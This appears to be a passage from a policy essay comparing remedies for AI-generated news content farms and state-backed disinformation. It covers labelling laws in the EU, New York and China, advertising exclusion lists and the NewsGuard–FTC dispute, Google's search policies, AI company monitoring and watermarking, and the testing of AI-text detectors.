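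China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, place duties on AI services, online platforms and users. AI services must add visible labels to content that could mislead the public and hidden labels to its file metadata. Platforms must look for these labels and mark posts as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated. Users can ask a service for unlabelled output if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

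The Chinese system does not rely entirely on publishers' honesty, because platforms do some of the checking. But it works better for images than for text, which loses its metadata when someone copies it into a web page. The platform must then look for other traces, and its detector may mistake human writing for AI output. The system also gives a government that already censors the press another way to supervise what people publish.

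| | EU | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text covered | Informs the public on matters of public interest | News that AI substantially created | AI-generated content that could mislead the public |
| Main exemption | Human review plus editorial responsibility | Eligible for copyright registration | Users can request unlabelled output but must label it |
| Who must act | Publishers | Publishers | AI services, platforms and users |
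| Status in December 2026 | In force since 2 August 2026 | Passed; governor's deadline is 31 December | In force since 1 September 2025 |

### What labels do to trust

An AI label can make people doubt an accurate headline. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label.

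Participants reacted this way largely because they assumed AI had written the labelled headlines without any human supervision. That assumption would usually be correct under the European rule, but it could be wrong under the New York bill, and a newsroom that carefully checked its AI drafts would then lose trust it deserved. R Street expects publishers to respond by labelling everything to be safe. If they did, readers could no longer use the label to tell careful articles from careless ones.

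Deliberate deceivers will ignore any labelling law, and they could benefit from one. Research on fact-checking warnings has found that when some false headlines carry a warning, people rate unmarked false headlines as more accurate. Readers who get used to AI labels might similarly trust an unlabelled article on a site like DC Weekly. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI labels on news sites.

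A labelling duty can still be worthwhile for publishers that authorities can find, because few of the newspapers in the American audit disclosed their AI use. The EU duty has applied for only four months, which is too short to produce much evidence. Researchers could check a random sample of the sites on Next's list for labels in articles from July and December 2026, then compare the results with those from similar sites outside the EU.

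### Cutting off advertising

Advertisers can use an exclusion list, such as NewsGuard's list of AI content farms, to stop their buying software from placing ads on particular sites. No general law requires advertisers to use one, and no one seems to have published a measurement of how much income a listed site loses.

Exclusion lists are unlikely to stop content farms if only some advertisers use them. In the earlier invented example, a site earned $5 per thousand views, so an unreviewed AI article that cost five cents needed 10 views to pay for itself. If exclusion lists cut the rate to $1, the AI article would need 50 views, which is still very few, while a human-written article that cost $20 would need 20,000 instead of 4,000. An incomplete boycott therefore harms a real newspaper listed by mistake much more than it harms a content farm.

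Ads still reach these sites despite the exclusion lists. About three years after NewsGuard began tracking AI-written sites, it found ads from well-known companies beside the false Coca-Cola story. An exclusion list can only block addresses that somebody has already identified, and a new address costs a few dollars. Advertisers could instead use an inclusion list, which limits their ads to approved sites. That would exclude every new content farm from the start, but also new and small legitimate outlets until somebody approved them.

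Advertising services could act more effectively by closing accounts than by blocking individual sites. Next found networks whose sites shared one advertising account, so closing that account could stop payments to all of them. An operator could open another account under a different name, but that is harder than registering a new web address. Google, which runs AdSense, is in the best position to close these accounts.

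Even a complete advertising ban would leave operators who sell links. It would also do little to Storm-1516, which does not depend on advertising.

### The dispute over reliability ratings

Advertisers also use ratings of established news outlets, and these ratings have become a political issue in the United States. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, and several Republican politicians accuse NewsGuard of bias against conservative media. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, has investigated NewsGuard. When the FTC allowed the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic to merge in 2025, it restricted the merged company's use of exclusion lists based on political or ideological viewpoints.

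NewsGuard sued in February 2026. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the company, argues that NewsGuard's ratings are opinions, which the First Amendment protects from government retaliation. The case has since reached a federal appeals court, where judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

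In August 2025, a federal judge granted Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, a preliminary injunction against an FTC investigation in a dispute similar to NewsGuard's. Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025) reports that the judge attributed the investigation to "retaliatory animus". The ruling was preliminary and concerned a different organisation, so it does not decide NewsGuard's case.

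Critics of the ratings also raise a free-speech concern, because one private company's judgement can reduce a publisher's income from many advertisers. NewsGuard mainly replies that it publishes its criteria, applies them equally to every outlet and leaves the decision to its customers. Lin and colleagues found that different groups of raters mostly agree on which sites are better, which gives the ratings some support. But the raters could share a bias, and they agree much less about how many sites fall below the kind of cut-off an exclusion list needs.

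The list of AI content farms should be harder to accuse of political bias, because its criteria concern the use and disclosure of AI rather than the content of the articles. But outsiders cannot easily check it for mistakes. Independent reviewers could examine a random sample of the listed sites and publish the error rate, and listed publishers could have a right of appeal. The government could let advertisers decide whether to use the list.

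### Removing sites from search and recommendations

Since March 2024, Google has banned "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help people. The rule applies whether people or AI models write the pages, so using AI does not in itself break it.

Google reported in April 2024 that its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, slightly more than the 40% it had expected. This is the closest to a measured effect for any remedy discussed here, and it reflects what people see, which matters more than how many sites exist. However, the figure combines the effects of the new policy and other changes to Google's ranking, and Google did not publish the data behind it.

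Independent evidence suggests that many sites got past the policy. Two years after it began, the leading AI-generated French sites still had a large audience, much of it apparently from Google, and Brown Brothers Media's articles appeared at the top of Google News. These cases do not rule out an effect, because the audience might have been larger without the policy.

Google's removal of nine French sites from Discover in November 2026 is a better opportunity to measure an effect. Readers will see less AI-generated text if established newspapers fill the space those sites left, but if other AI content farms fill it, the removal will have changed only which operators earn the money. Médiamétrie's audience figures for the following months could help show which happened.

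One objection is that Google has great power over publishers and can make mistakes. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google unfairly demotes news publishers under a related policy against outside content that benefits from an established site's reputation. Such cases can be hard to judge, as with the four removed sites that used newspapers' own addresses. Google could make errors easier to correct by telling publishers why it removed them and offering a prompt appeal. These explanations would also help farms avoid detection, but without them honest publishers would have to guess why they lost readers.

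### What AI companies can do

AI companies can monitor how people use their models and close accounts that break the rules the companies set. The cases they publish cannot show how many violations they missed.

Open models limit the effect of monitoring and bans. Musser's calculations imply that once a good open model is available, monitoring can add little to a propagandist's costs. The network behind DC Weekly's successors already seems to run open models. Bans may still delay an operation and reveal how it works, and they should affect careless or unskilled users more than well-funded ones.

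Content farms could be easier for AI companies to spot than propagandists. A customer who has a model reword thousands of newspaper articles a day leaves an obvious pattern, even if each request looks harmless. But news agencies and translation companies also process large numbers of articles, so an AI company would need to examine what customers do with the text. Rewording is also simple enough for a modest open model, so an operator who lost access could easily switch to one.

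Machine-readable marks are meant to help even when nobody monitors the user. For example, a model can slightly favour certain words in a pattern that software designed for the purpose can detect. The mark weakens if someone rewrites or translates the text, and a person who controls an open model can turn the marking off. Tech Policy Press' *The EU’s AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* notes that the EU's code was published before there were common standards for evaluating these methods, so companies will at first rely largely on their own tests.

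According to the European Commission's list, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code's section on marking. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies that release widely used open models, are not on the list. The legal duty still applies to them if they offer their systems in the EU, but it cannot prevent a user elsewhere from running a modified copy of their models.

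AI companies also decide which sources their chatbots use. When NPR asked chatbots about election candidates, Gemini cited none of the imitation local news sites that ChatGPT relied on, so better filtering is possible. But filtering may not keep false claims out of answers. In GDI's small trial with Claude, blocking Kremlin-aligned sites did not reduce the number of answers that agreed with false claims.

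This remedy also has drawbacks for ordinary people. Monitoring means that a company's software, and sometimes its staff, examines what they write, though the company can limit this by investigating only unusual patterns of use. A strict filter could also hide small outlets that are the only source on a local subject, and a company can limit that risk by warning readers about a doubtful source instead of removing it.

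### Measuring the problem properly

Better data would show which of the other remedies work, though it would not directly reduce the number of false articles. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms and search engines, and detailed rules for these requests have applied since 29 October 2025. Researchers could ask how many people saw links to known AI content farms before and after a policy change.

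The same law requires the largest platforms to publish a record of the ads they show on their own pages, but not of the ads that Google's software places on other people's websites. Google could publish an annual total of payments to the sites on NewsGuard's and Next's lists, which would show whether exclusion is working, without naming any advertiser or revealing anything about individual readers. AI companies could similarly report how many chatbot answers cite those sites, without releasing anyone's conversations.

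Researchers also need collections of articles from before 2022, both to measure a detector's false positives and to establish what publishers produced before ChatGPT. They need later samples just as much for comparison, but publishers are blocking the Internet Archive, which puts those samples at risk. An archive could ease publishers' fear that AI companies will copy their articles if it kept the full text closed to the public and let approved researchers run their software on it.

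Independent tests of detectors need to be much larger than most have been. If a detector makes no mistakes on *n* human-written articles, the 95% upper limit for its false positive rate is about 3/*n*. A perfect result on 300 articles is consistent with a rate of up to 1%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 articles. Testing ten languages and five subjects to that standard would take 3,000 articles for each of the 50 combinations, or 150,000. Collecting enough pre-2022 news is realistic in widely used languages, but not in those with few news outlets.

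Sensitivity is harder to establish because it depends on how people edit the output and changes with every new model, as Binoculars' failure on the newer Wix sites showed. A testing body would have to repeat its tests at least once or twice a year, using samples the detector's maker has never seen.

### Different remedies for different publishers

For careless newsrooms, the most promising remedy is a duty to check facts before publication, with a label on any article that nobody has checked. Based on the audit's figures, AI use may have raised the share of inaccurate newspaper articles by nearly two percentage points, which is roughly the most that such a duty could reverse. Because heavy AI use is concentrated in certain newspaper chains, a few owners could achieve much of this improvement by changing their policies. Rottman notes that union contracts have so far produced the strongest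 limits on AI in newsrooms. The contracts avoid the free-speech problem because the government does not write them, but they cover only unionized newspapers.

In France, a few hundred operators run most of the known advertising-funded farms. These farms depend on traffic and ad income, and Google provides both, so it could do more than any other company to curb them by closing operators' advertising accounts and removing their whole networks from Discover at the same time. If it acts on one site at a time, an operator can move the same articles to a new address. Fines for breaking labelling rules would add some pressure on operators in the EU, but probably not enough on their own.

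These remedies would do little to stop state-backed deception, because its operators can ignore labelling laws, do without advertising revenue and run open models. Exposing their sites has not been enough either, since DC Weekly's operators responded by opening many more. Their most successful stories reach people through social media accounts, so platforms could do more by acting quickly against networks of false accounts and stolen news brands than by counting AI-generated pages.

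Accurate coverage also matters. Chatbots did better in NPR's test, which used stories that NewsGuard had already fact-checked, than in GDI's, which used claims that mainstream outlets had barely covered. The two tests used different questions and models, so the gap does not measure the effect of a fact-check. A more direct test would be to ask chatbots the same questions about a false claim just before and after fact-checkers publish an article on it.
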